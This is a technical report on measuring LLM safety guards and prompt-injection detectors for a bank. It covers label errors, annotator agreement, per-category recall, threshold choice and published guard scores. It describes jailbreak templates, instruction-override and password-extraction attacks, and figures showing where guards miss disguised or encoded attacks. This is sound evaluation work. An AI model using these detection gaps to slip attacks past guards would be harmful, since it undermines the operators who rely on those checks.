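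OR-Bench followed in 2024 and is far larger, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories. According to *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote them as harmless prompts that still sound harmful, and a group of models filtered the results. A hard subset contains a little over 1,000 prompts that several strong chatbots refused.

In the 35-guard comparison by Oblakov and colleagues, the median guard flagged 10.0% of the safe XSTest prompts and 58.3% of the hard OR-Bench subset. Their own guard flagged 35.6% and 60.7%. Guards differ widely on OR-Bench. The open guard YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B has a combined score of 0.870 there, so it must have flagged no more than 23% of the hard subset.

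Results on one of these sets don't predict results on another. Of the thirteen guards that Lek and colleagues compared, WildGuard had the highest F1 on XSTest, at 94.55. With that score, it can have made at most 23 errors on the 450 prompts, so it flagged at most 9% of the safe ones. But it flagged 23% of the harmless prompts with alarming wording from PHTest, a similar set that a program generated. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a similar difference for chatbots, whose scores on a new test of false refusals rose with their OR-Bench scores but had a weak negative correlation with their XSTest scores.

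Two papers that cite the same benchmark may use different prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 214 of the safe XSTest prompts and a manually filtered subset of 962 OR-Bench prompts.

OR-Bench is worth filtering by hand because Zhou and colleagues found many harmful prompts that it labels safe. One of these, in the hard subset, is a request for ways to make illicit funds look legitimate in financial records. The bank's guard should flag that prompt, but the flag would count as an error under OR-Bench's label. Zhou and colleagues attribute the wrong labels to the filter, which checked a language model's reply to each prompt instead of the prompt itself. A harmful prompt could therefore pass as harmless if the model answered it cautiously.

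Selecting hard prompts raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 1% of the 80,000 prompts, or 800, are harmful, and that strong chatbots refuse half of those but only 1% of the harmless ones. The hard subset, made up of the refused prompts, would then contain 400 harmful prompts and 792 harmless ones, so about a third of its labels would be wrong. The real share of wrong labels is unknown, but a high false positive rate on this subset could partly come from harmful prompts that the guard flagged correctly.

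The bank can also look for the words that cause false positives in its own guard. Zhou and colleagues delete parts of a refused prompt, resubmitting what remains each time, until any further deletion would end the refusal. For a question about how to kill a Python process, the only word left is "kill". They then have a language model write new harmless prompts around such fragments. They did this with chatbots, but it should work on any guard that returns a verdict. Prompts found this way help diagnose a guard, but they can't be used to estimate its false positive rate, because the guard's own mistakes determined which words they contain.

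### Deciding what counts as an attack

Before anyone labels a prompt, the bank has to decide whether its guard should flag harmful intent, attempts to manipulate the model, or both. That decision determines the label for a harmless request inside a jailbreak template, such as a request for a pancake recipe that also tells the model to ignore all rules.

| Prompt | Flag harm only | Flag manipulation only | Flag either |
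|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Attack | Benign | Attack |
| Harmful request in a jailbreak template | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Harmless request in a jailbreak template | Benign | Attack | Attack |
| Plain harmless request | Benign | Benign | Benign |

Whether the policy covers jailbreak attempts as well as harmful requests can change a guard's scores more than retraining would. Suppose a guard flags 450 of 500 harmful requests, 20 of 1,000 plain harmless ones, and 80 of 100 harmless ones in jailbreak templates. If the policy covers only harm, the guard has 90% recall, 82% precision and a false positive rate of 9.1%. If it also covers jailbreak attempts, the same verdicts give 88% recall, 96% precision and a false positive rate of 2%.

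Flagging prompts for either harm or manipulation is useful to the bank, because someone who tries a jailbreak template on a harmless question may be checking whether it works. But the guard then also blocks people who are just playing. Oblakov and colleagues' policy covers both harm and manipulation, but counts role-play as an attack only when the user employs it to get around the rules. In one block of synthetic training data, they fixed each label before adding a role-play wrapper. Of the 84 wrappers, 78 appear with both labels, so the guard can't learn to treat those 78 as harmful in themselves.

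Prompts that quote other text need their own labelling rule. Zhou and colleagues criticise an earlier program, ORFuzz, because almost half of its supposedly harmless prompts ask a chatbot to repeat a sentence, and that sentence is often malicious. They argue that repeating a malicious sentence can do harm, so a refusal is reasonable. But a bank customer who pastes in a scam email and asks whether it is genuine is doing what the bank would want. The rule could label a prompt benign if it asks the assistant to assess harmful text, and an attack if it asks the assistant to copy, improve or obey that text.

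It's safest to record separately whether each prompt asks for something harmful and whether it tries to manipulate the model. The bank can then compute the label under any of the three policies, and nobody has to reread the prompts if the policy changes.

### How far annotators agree

Two people who apply the same policy will still disagree on some prompts. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

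κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of prompts on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Young reports a kappa of 0.89 for his 145 new prompts. About 93% of them are attacks, so two annotators who labelled at random in that proportion would agree 87% of the time. A kappa of 0.89 therefore corresponds to agreement on 98.6% of the prompts, or about two disagreements. Two more disagreements would have lowered kappa to about 0.79, so the figure depends heavily on how a few prompts were labelled.

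Oblakov and colleagues collected figures for other projects.

| Project | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Fleiss' kappa | 0.55–0.72 |
| Aegis | Share of agreement | About 74% |
| PolyGuard | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 and 0.94 |

PolyGuard is a multilingual moderation tool, not the *POLY-GUARD* benchmark of Kang and colleagues. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement among more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels. The Aegis figure of 74% agreement is not corrected for chance. If two annotators each called half the prompts harmful, it would mean a kappa of only 0.48. Oblakov and colleagues have no agreement figure for their own training data because they kept the original sources' labels.

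High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because two annotators who follow the same bad rule can agree on every prompt. Low agreement is more informative, since it usually means the policy is unclear or the prompts are ambiguous.

Language models cost less than human annotators, but their labels can change from one run to the next. The Mozilla.ai team ran the judge model FlowJudge three times on the same data to assess whether an agent had called its software tools correctly. The F1 was 0.5 each time, but the kappa between any two runs was only 0.26 or 0.27. FlowJudge was not trained for this task, and a model might label prompts more consistently. Running the model twice and comparing the answers is still worthwhile.

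### What wrong labels do to the scores

If 5% of the "attacks" in a test are in truth harmless, a perfect guard passes them, and the test counts each one as a miss. The guard's measured recall is then 95%. More generally,

measured recall = (1 − e) r + e f

where e is the share of attack labels that are wrong, r is the guard's true recall and f is the share of the mislabelled harmless prompts that it flags. A program that flags everything still scores 100%, and the only way to score above 95% on this test is to flag some harmless prompts.

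Errors of this size can decide whether a guard passes. Suppose ten of the bank's 200 fraud prompts are harmless. The guard catches 179 of the 190 real attacks, or 94%, and correctly allows the ten harmless prompts. Its measured catch rate is 179 out of 200, or 89.5%, which is below the required 90%.

Wrong labels among the benign prompts distort the results even more, because the false positive rate should be so small:

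measured false positive rate = (1 − b) f + b r

Here b is the share of "benign" prompts that are really attacks, and f is the guard's true false positive rate. If b is 2% and f is 0.5%, a guard with 90% recall appears to flag 2.3% of benign prompts, more than four times the true rate. A guard with the same f that catches only half the attacks appears to flag 1.5%. The weaker guard looks better because it misses more of the mislabelled attacks.

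### Settling disputed prompts

The natural moment to check a label is when the guard gets a prompt wrong. But if the team re-examines only the misses, every correction removes a miss and raises the guard's recall. Attacks that the guard flagged and that are really harmless stay in the file as successes. Reviewers who know the verdict may also lean towards it. The bank can avoid both problems by settling the labels before it runs the guard:

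1. The bank writes down its policy, with examples of borderline prompts, and gives the document a version number.
2. Two annotators label every prompt independently. They see attacks and benign prompts in random order, without the original labels, the sources or any guard's score.
3. A third person reviews every prompt on which the two disagree. The organiser mixes in a random tenth of the prompts on which they agreed, without marking which is which, to estimate how often both annotators are wrong.
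4. For each prompt, the reviewer writes down the most plausible harmless reading and the most plausible harmful one, then chooses between them and names the policy rule that decided it. (Islam and colleagues train their guard to compare two readings in much the same way.)
5. If no rule settles the matter, the bank adds one and relabels every prompt that the new rule covers, including those nobody disputed.
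6. Prompts that remain ambiguous get the label "unresolved". The bank leaves them out of the main scores, reports how many there are, and shows how the scores would change if they all counted as attacks or all as benign.
7. The bank freezes the file, records the date and only then runs the guard.

Setting ambiguous prompts aside has a precedent. PHTest labels some of its prompts controversial and others harmless, and Lek and colleagues tested their guards only on the harmless ones. Excluding ambiguous prompts makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, so the number excluded should be reported with the score.

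Someone will still find a wrong label after the run. The organiser can then send the prompt back to reviewers who don't know the guard's verdict, together with similar prompts that the guard handled correctly. If a label changes, the bank recomputes the scores of every guard it has tested on the file, including earlier versions.

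## Computing recall and precision for each category

Once the bank has frozen its labels and run the guard, every prompt in the file has a label, a harm category and a verdict. The bank can then find recall for each category by counting. Precision is harder to compute because it depends on false alarms, which often have no category.

### Recall, and the trouble with precision

For category k, recall is

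Rₖ = TPₖ / nₖ

where nₖ is the number of attack prompts in the category and TPₖ is how many of them the guard flags. The same formula works for an evasion family or a language. If a prompt belongs to two categories, the tester counts it in both and says so, because the category totals then add up to more than the whole file.

Precision also needs the false positives:

Pₖ = TPₖ / (TPₖ + FPₖ)

Each attack prompt has a known category, so the tester can compute recall for each category even if the guard outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". Precision also requires FPₖ, the number of harmless prompts wrongly flagged as category k. If the guard flags a harmless question about a transfer and outputs only "unsafe", the tester can't tell whether to count the error under fraud, money laundering or another category, and so can't calculate FPₖ.

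To compute precision for each category, the tester has to assign every false positive to a category. If the guard outputs a category when it flags a prompt, the tester can use that. Otherwise, the tester needs a separate set of benign prompts for each category.

### Guards that name a category

One-against-the-rest scoring treats each category as a separate yes-or-no test. For fraud, a true positive is a fraud prompt that the guard labels as fraud. Any other prompt it labels as fraud is a false positive, even if the prompt is another kind of attack.

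Suppose a guard flags 90 of 100 fraud prompts but labels only 60 of them as fraud and the other 30 as privacy violations. Its recall on fraud is 90% if the tester counts all flags and 60% if the tester counts only correct labels. The 30 mislabeled prompts also lower its precision on privacy, although it was right to flag them. The 90% figure is enough for an application that blocks every flagged prompt, but the 60% figure also matters if the application responds differently to each category, such as by showing a helpline number for self-harm and alerting an investigator for fraud.

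Meta's original *Llama Guard* paper describes two versions of this scoring. In "1-vs-all", the tester runs the guard once for each category, with only that category's definition in the instruction, and counts all other prompts, including other attacks, as negatives. In "1-vs-benign", the tester drops the other attacks, leaving only benign prompts as negatives. The paper warns that this can give optimistic results, since attacks from neighbouring categories are often the hardest prompts to tell apart.

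Meta scored its own guard, Llama Guard, with the stricter method and two commercial moderation services with the looser one, because the services' categories are fixed and don't match Meta's. For each category, Meta reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which for a detector that scores at random is about equal to the share of positives. On illegal weapons, Llama Guard got 0.798 and OpenAI's service got 0.035. About 2% of the prompts in that comparison were positives, so OpenAI's service did little better than chance. It has no category for weapons, so its low score reflects the mismatch between the two lists more than the quality of the service.

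The mismatch in categories can also lower Llama Guard's scores. On OpenAI's test set, it scored 0.847 when any unsafe verdict counted as correct, but lower on the individual categories. OpenAI has separate categories for hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, which Llama Guard does not distinguish.

Some applications run several detectors, such as one for personal data and one for harmful content. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* uses a test file in which each prompt has a true-or-false label for every detector. Each false alarm can then be counted against the detector that raised it, so precision can be computed for each detector.

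### Guards that only say "unsafe"

If a guard doesn't name a category when it flags a prompt, the tester counts false positives using the benign look-alikes written for each category. FPₖ is the number of category k's look-alikes that the guard flags. This assigns each false alarm by the prompt's subject, regardless of what the guard mistook it for. That is usually good enough, because the operator mainly wants to know which harmless subjects the guard blocks. The tester reports false alarms on ordinary traffic as one overall rate, without assigning them to categories.

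Precision by category cannot be computed after testing unless the test set included safe look-alikes matched to each category. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares fourteen guards on 79,331 prompts and reports recall for eight harm categories. It could not have reported precision for those categories because all its safe prompts come from a single collection.

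A hypothetical guard shows what the two rates reveal together. Each of its four categories has as many look-alikes as attacks.

| Category | Attacks caught | Recall | Look-alikes flagged | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 60 of 1,000 | 6% | 94.1% |
| B | 552 of 600 | 92% | 138 of 600 | 23% | 80.0% |
| C | 255 of 300 | 85% | 15 of 300 | 5% | 94.4% |
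| D | 35 of 100 | 35% | 2 of 100 | 2% | 94.6% |
| Pooled | 1,792 of 2,000 | 89.6% | 215 of 2,000 | 10.75% | 89.3% |

In the pooled row, the guard catches nine in ten attacks, and nine in ten of its flags are correct. But it misses 65 of 100 attacks in category D, and it blocks nearly one in four harmless prompts about the subject of B. Category D also has the highest precision of the four, since the guard hardly ever flags prompts on that subject and nearly all the flags it does raise are correct.

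Counting all 215 false alarms against every category would make any small category look bad. D would have a precision of 35 / (35 + 215), or 14%, and A would have a precision of 950 / (950 + 215), or 82%, but most of that difference comes from the number of attacks in each category.

Adding benign prompts, including look-alikes, lowers precision. If category B had 1,200 look-alikes and the guard still flagged 23% of them, its precision would fall from 80% to 67%. The false positive rate would stay the same, so it is the better number to compare across categories.

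### Pooled recall and the category mean

Pooled recall weights each category by its number of prompts, and the unweighted mean gives every category the same weight:

R_pooled = Σₖ nₖ Rₖ / Σₖ nₖ

R_mean = (1/K) Σₖ Rₖ

Here K is the number of categories. The unweighted mean in the example is (95 + 92 + 85 + 35) / 4 = 76.75%, almost 13 points below the pooled figure. This difference comes entirely from how many prompts the tester wrote for each category. With equal numbers, the pooled figure would also have been 76.75%.

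D makes up 5% of the attacks. If the guard caught no D attacks, pooled recall would fall by only 1.75 points, to 87.85%, and a rise in A's recall from 95% to 98.5% would cancel the loss. The unweighted mean would fall to 68%.

However, the unweighted mean is not necessarily fairer, because it assumes that attackers try every category equally often and gives a category of 100 prompts, with its wide interval, as much influence as one of 1,000. An operator who knows something about real attacks can instead weight each category by its share of them. If half of all attacks were in D and the rest were spread evenly over the other three, recall would be 62.8%. An operator couldn't tell from any of these averages that D is the problem, so the tester should also report the lowest category recall.

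### Precision when attacks are rare

In the example, half the prompts are attacks. To find the precision in real traffic, let π be the share of attacks in that traffic, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Of N prompts, πN are attacks and the guard flags rπN of them. It also flags f(1 − π)N of the benign ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

P = πr / ( πr + (1 − π)f )

Suppose the bank's guard catches 89.6% of attacks, one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and the guard flags 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. A million prompts then contain 1,000 attacks, of which the guard catches 896. It also flags 9,990 harmless prompts, so 896 of its 10,886 flags are right, a precision of 8.2%. If its false positive rate were 0.1% instead, it would flag 999 harmless prompts and its precision would be 47%.

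| Share of attacks | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.2% | 47% |

When attacks become ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to be about ten times lower to keep the same precision. Solving the formula for f gives the rate that an operator needs:

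f = πr(1 − P) / ( (1 − π)P )

For half the flags to be right at one attack per 1,000, the bank's guard may flag at most 0.09% of harmless prompts.

The guard's precision is only 8.2%, even though it lets through 99% of harmless prompts. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when it flags a prompt. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to defences against impersonation, and notes that more false alarms may be justified when a flag triggers a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. An operator rarely knows π exactly, so the paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of values, and doing so separately for settings where the share of attacks differs. The bank could calculate one range for general questions and another for requests to move money.

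The value of f has to come from ordinary traffic. The 10.75% in the four-category example comes from look-alikes, which are harder than most real prompts, so using it here would make precision look worse than it is. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured how the mix of benign cases affects precision. Unlike input guards, their detectors read the record of an agent's tool calls after a session and decide whether an attacker had taken over the agent. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision was 0.076, about twelve false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of difficult benign sessions moved that precision between 0.039 and 0.117. In the eleven earlier evaluations they examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none varied the share.

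When positives are rare, a few errors can change precision a lot. Oblakov and colleagues used two different testing programs to run HiveTraceGuard-Pro on the same 945 Russian replies, 61 of which were harmful.

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies caught | 51 of 61 | 50 of 61 |
| Safe replies flagged | 23 of 884 | 38 of 884 |
| Precision | 0.689 | 0.568 |

Oblakov and colleagues point out that fifteen extra false positives and one extra miss account for the whole 12-point drop in precision. The false positive rate rose by only 1.7 points, from 2.6% to 4.3%. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and safe replies, the same recall and false positive rates would have given precisions of 97% and 95%.

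### One threshold, chosen on development data

All these figures change with the threshold. The tester should fix it on development data before running the test:

1. The bank decides how many false alarms it can accept. With 10,000 conversations a day and one prompt in each, a rate of 0.1% means about ten a day.
2. It runs the guard on benign development traffic and sets the threshold so that 0.1% of the prompts score above it.
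3. It freezes the threshold and runs the guard on the test set.
4. It reports the false positive rate that it actually measured on the test set's ordinary traffic, next to the 0.1% it aimed for, and then recall and look-alike false positives for each category.

Step 2 needs a lot of benign prompts, because a 0.1% threshold is determined by a single prompt if there are only 1,000, compared with about ten if there are 10,000.

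In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) evaluated detectors of injected instructions at four very low false positive rates. For each target rate, they computed recall and the false positive rate over a range of thresholds, interpolated between them, and adjusted the result until the actual rate was within 25% of the target. Their own detector, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had an AUC of 0.998. The last column below is calculated from their results using the formula above.

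| False positive rate | Recall | Precision at one attack per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 49% |

So a detector with a nearly perfect AUC missed more than half the attacks at the strictest setting. The older detectors did much worse. The best of them caught 9.4% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Jacob and colleagues set these thresholds on the same data that they used to report recall, and they say that they should have used validation data. The reported recall is therefore what each detector could achieve with a well-placed threshold, and an operator who has to choose one in advance may get a different false positive rate. The strictest threshold is the least certain, because the evaluation set had about 24,000 prompts, including attacks, and 0.05% of the benign ones is fewer than twelve. The comparison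 may also favour their own detector, since its training data contained the same four attack strategies as the evaluation set, though with different phrases and source datasets.

Some guards leave operators little room to adjust the threshold. At the default of 0.5, Meta's PromptGuard caught 22.8% of the attacks in this test and flagged 2.9% of the benign prompts. At 0.999, it still flagged 1.8% of the benign prompts. Reducing that to 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, where recall was 12.8%. For some other detectors, no usable threshold met the strictest false-positive targets, presumably because too many benign prompts shared the top score.

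Another common method is to pick the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data. Shire and Kim (2026) did this in *PIDS-Bench* for detectors they trained with five random seeds. For one architecture, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across seeds, probably because the detectors separated the validation data almost perfectly, so nearly every threshold gave about the same F1. A false-alarm budget at least ties the threshold to something the operator cares about.

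### Separate thresholds for categories

An operator could try to raise category D's 35% recall by lowering the threshold for D, but only if the guard returns a separate score for each category. If it returns a single "unsafe" score, the application would have to know what a prompt is about before choosing a threshold, and it would then hardly need the guard. The application does know which channel the text came through, and often its language. The bank could therefore use a lower threshold for text from uploaded documents than for typed messages without changing the guard.

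A guard with category scores flags a prompt if

sₖ(x) > tₖ for at least one k

where sₖ(x) is the prompt's score in category k and tₖ is that category's threshold. The false alarms add up. With twelve categories, each set to flag 0.1% of ordinary traffic, the guard as a whole could flag up to 1.2%. The operator therefore has to divide one overall budget among the categories and check the total on benign traffic.

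There are two good reasons to set a separate threshold for each category. The first is that missing a weapons prompt, for example, does far more harm than missing a mild insult. The second is that a score of 0.8 means different things in different categories. In either case, the bank needs enough development prompts in each category to set the threshold, and different prompts to test it.

Low recall alone does not justify lowering the threshold, because the guard may rank the attacks badly. In the example, the guard flags only 2% of D's look-alikes, so there is room to lower the threshold and see how many more attacks it catches. If most of D's attacks score below most of its look-alikes, changing the threshold won't help and the guard needs better training data.

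Choosing a better threshold helped little in published attempts. Oblakov and colleagues used the labels in their three development sets to find the best threshold for each, but this raised the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe prompts by at most 0.003. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on their trained detectors, looking for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and flagged no more than 10% of a set of harmless prompts on security topics from public sources. No architecture or seed had one. For the architecture that came closest, the lowest false positive rate was still 23% on average.

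### The dispute over the headline number

People who choose a guard usually want one number to rank by, and researchers disagree about which.

Harsh and colleagues rank guards by recall because they consider a missed attack more harmful than a false alarm. Alibaba's Qwen Guard comes first in their table, with 84.0% recall and 68.8% precision, which together imply that it flagged about 46% of the safe prompts. Some of those flags may be correct, since the labels come from a toxicity score with a cut-off of 0.5, and about four-fifths of the "safe" prompts score between 0.3 and 0.5. Qwen Guard ranks first because its middle label, "controversial", was counted as unsafe. When Harsh and colleagues counted that label as safe, recall was 46.8% and precision 89.1%, which would put the same model tenth. Ranking by recall therefore favours stricter settings.

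F1 is supposed to prevent this by including precision. The public GuardBench leaderboard uses it, and rejects the area under the precision-recall curve on the grounds that it overemphasises precision at the expense of recall. But F1 depends on the share of attacks in the test. For a program that flags everything, it is

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues, 54.7% of the prompts are unsafe. A program that flags every prompt would therefore have an F1 score of 0.707 on it, higher than eight of the fourteen guards.

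XSafety is the extreme case. In the comparison by Oblakov and colleagues, the three guards with the highest F1 on it flagged nearly every benign prompt. The top guard scored 96.0 out of 100 and flagged all of them, which is only possible if at least 92% of the prompts it was scored on are harmful. Another of the three scored 71.7 and also flagged every benign prompt. If both were scored on the same prompts, the second guard missed about 40% of the attacks, yet it still had a higher F1 than the more selective guards outside the top three.

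The same dependence distorts averages over several datasets. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, leads with the mean F1 over WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. About 44% of XSTest prompts are unsafe, compared with 7% of ToxicChat prompts. A guard with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both would have an F1 of 92 on XSTest and 70 on ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis also shows recall and the share of safe prompts allowed in separate charts, and advises operators of high-stakes systems to prioritize recall on the kinds of harm relevant to them over the overall F1.

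F2 is a compromise for those who care more about misses. Lin, You and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-Guard*, define it from precision P and recall R as

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

In terms of counts, this equals 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP), where FN is the number of misses, so one miss costs as much as four false alarms. Lin and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 to write a short analysis before its verdict, then tested it on WildGuardTest, which has 754 harmful and 945 benign prompts. Recall rose from 66.3% to 86.3%. F1 rose from 0.770 to 0.842 and F2 from 0.702 to 0.855. False positives went up from about 44 to 142, or from 5% to 15% of the benign prompts. (Their error analysis puts the earlier count at 34, but the precision and recall they report imply 44.)

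For someone who accepts the four-to-one weighting, this is a clear improvement. But a program that flags everything has an F2 of 0.80 on this test, compared with 0.702 for the original Llama Guard 3, so by F2 the bank would do better to block all its customers than to install the original guard.

Oblakov and colleagues avoid this problem in their own ranking. For each test that contains both attacks and benign prompts, their score is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of benign prompts passed. A guard that flags everything scores zero, and the share of attacks in the test doesn't affect the score. But the score changes little between low false positive rates. At 90% recall, raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 5% lowers the score only from 0.947 to 0.924, while precision at one attack per 1,000 prompts falls from 47% to 2%.

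Recall at a fixed false positive rate, the measure used in PromptShield, handles that range best. A guard can't improve its score by flagging more prompts, because the tester sets the false positive rate, and the score doesn't depend on the number of attacks in the test. This measure can also reverse a ranking based on AUC. Of the older detectors that Jacob and colleagues tested, PromptGuard had the highest AUC, at 0.874, but it caught 12.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, while InjecGuard, with an AUC of 0.765, caught 20.4%. The result still depends on the prompts tested. Meta had reported 71% recall for PromptGuard at the same false positive rate on its own data.

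For the bank, the best single number is recall at a fixed false positive rate on ordinary traffic, provided it is reported with the lowest category recall and the highest look-alike false positive rate. If the false positive rate on ordinary traffic were 0.1% in the four-category example, the report would give 89.6% recall at that rate, a lowest category recall of 35% (D), and a highest look-alike false positive rate of 23% (B).

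If a guard returns just a verdict, the bank can only report its recall and false positive rate as they are. If one such guard has higher recall and another has fewer false alarms, the bank has to decide how many blocked customers it would accept to stop one more attack.

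## What category scores have shown about existing guards

Several research groups have tested guards that anyone can download and published separate scores for different kinds of attack. These scores often reverse the ranking that a pooled score would give, but some of the most extreme ones reflect how the testers labelled the prompts or ran the guard.

### Two guards from one company

Fomin ran two of Meta's guards, Llama Guard 3 8B and Prompt Guard 2, on the 105,000 prompts collected for the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) tests.

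| | Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 97.4% | 36.7% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 28.9% | 48.5% |
| Instructions hidden in emails, tables or code caught | 27.4% | 37.3% |
| Attempts to extract a password caught | 15.2% | 100.0% |
| Benign prompts flagged | 3.0% | 0.4% |

The profiles are nearly opposite because Llama Guard screens for harmful content, while Prompt Guard 2 screens for attempts to override instructions. Llama Guard does much worse when a story hides the aim of a request. Getting a chatbot to reveal a password also doesn't clearly fall under any of its fourteen hazard categories.

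The injection detector protectai-v2 has a similar pattern of scores to Prompt Guard 2. In Fomin's tests it caught 0% of plain harmful requests and 73.6% of jailbreaks, so it more likely failed on JailbreakBench in the GuardNet test because it was built to detect injections than because it had memorised test data.

With the four kinds of attack pooled, Prompt Guard 2 catches about 55% of attack prompts and Llama Guard about 26%. Plain harmful requests barely affect these figures because they make up only 920 of roughly 38,000 attacks. An operator whose users mostly type plain harmful requests would choose Prompt Guard 2 based on the pooled figures, but it would miss almost two in three of those requests. Running both guards would catch at least 97.4% of plain harmful requests and between 48.5% and 77.4% of jailbreaks, and would flag at most 3.4% of benign prompts.

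The 100% on password extraction is less informative than it looks. All 10,114 prompts come from one family of datasets, and each contains the same standing instruction, which gives the model a password and forbids revealing it. Prompt Guard 2 received the instruction and the user's message as one text, so it may have reacted to the instruction. To find out, a tester would have to pair the same instruction with harmless questions and count the false alarms.

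Differences in strictness can also distort a comparison by category. At its default threshold, Fomin's own probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 48.5% for Prompt Guard 2, but it flagged 6.8% of benign prompts. When its threshold was set to match Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate of 0.4%, the probe caught only 20.4% of jailbreaks.

### Results by domain

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards on policies from eight domains, with a harmless counterpart for each unsafe example. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100.

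| Guard | Online communities | EU AI Act | Finance | Law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, used as a guard | 75.7 | 50.8 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 49.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 70.5 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 51.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 47.2 | 50.4 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.9 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.5 |

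GPT-4o has the highest score of all 19 guards on online communities, and Granite Guardian 3B has the highest on finance. A bank could not see from an average over domains that Granite is better suited to banks than to social networks.

A newer version can also do worse in one domain while doing better in another. Llama Guard 4 caught 54.8% of unsafe examples from messaging platforms, up from 36.3% for Llama Guard 2, but it caught 3.8% of those based on the EU AI Act, down from 53.4%.

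Recall by domain, like pooled recall, needs a false positive rate beside it. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the unsafe examples about law, more than any other guard, but its F1 of 62.2 implies a precision of about 49%. If the safe and unsafe examples are equally numerous, it also flagged around nine in ten of the safe ones.

Llama Guard 3 1B's scores are suspicious for a different reason. They are about what random guessing would produce, with recall between 44% and 53% in every domain and precision always close to 50%. But when Oblakov and colleagues ran this guard in its published prompt format, it caught 68% of undisguised harmful requests in Russian and flagged 9% of the benign ones. The near-random scores may therefore come from how the benchmark ran the guard.

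ShieldGemma's zeros are simpler to explain, because Google designed it for four kinds of harm (sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate, and harassment) that mostly exclude breaches of financial or legal rules.

### Plain and disguised requests

The test set WildGuardTest marks which prompts have an adversarial style, such as role-play or a fictional frame, and some of those prompts are harmless. Lin and colleagues used it to compare the original Llama Guard 3 8B with two versions they had trained on the same 1,000 examples, one to give only a verdict and the other, Reflect-Guard, to write a short analysis first. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates.

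| | Original | Verdict only | Analysis, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised attacks caught, of 341 | 175 (51.3%) | 288 (84.5%) | 314 (92.1%) |
| Plain attacks caught, of 413 | 325 (78.7%) | 355 (86.0%) | 337 (81.6%) |
| Benign prompts in an adversarial style flagged, of 455 | 32 (7%) | 77 (17%) | 128 (28%) |
| Other benign prompts flagged, of 490 | 12 (2%) | 21 (4%) | 14 (3%) |

The original guard has a pooled recall of 66.3%, but its recall differs by 27 points between plain and disguised attacks. Reflect-Guard closes this gap but wrongly flags more harmless prompts, almost all of which look like attacks. Precision fell from 84.5% to 71.0% on prompts in an adversarial style and hardly changed on the others. Someone who writes fiction with a chatbot would notice the change, but someone who asks ordinary questions would not.

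The two trained versions have nearly the same F2 (0.856 and 0.855), but Reflect-Guard catches 26 more disguised attacks than the verdict-only version, misses 18 more plain ones and flags 51 more harmless prompts written in an adversarial style. Which version is better depends on the application. These results come from a single training run of each version, so the smaller differences might not reappear in another.

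Splitting the results by attack method shows a similar weakness. The original guard caught 89.7% of 282 prompts from JailbreakBench. Of its 29 misses, 20 were among the 82 prompts that a language model had written to sound plausible. It caught only 75.6% of those 82, while Reflect-Guard caught 95.1%. More than half of Reflect-Guard's 103 remaining misses on WildGuardTest involve two kinds of harm that were rare in the training examples, private information (32) and stereotypes and discrimination (26).

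### Altered text and encoded prompts

Oblakov and colleagues applied their eight changes of spelling or style to 345 harmful Russian requests and the 450 benign ones, then compared the results with those on the unchanged requests.

| Guard | Attacks missed, plain → altered | Benign flagged, plain → altered | F1, plain → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% → 13% | 2% → 13% | 0.88 → 0.85 |
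| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% → 15% | 3% → 5% | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10% → 21% | 3% → 3% | 0.81 → 0.86 |
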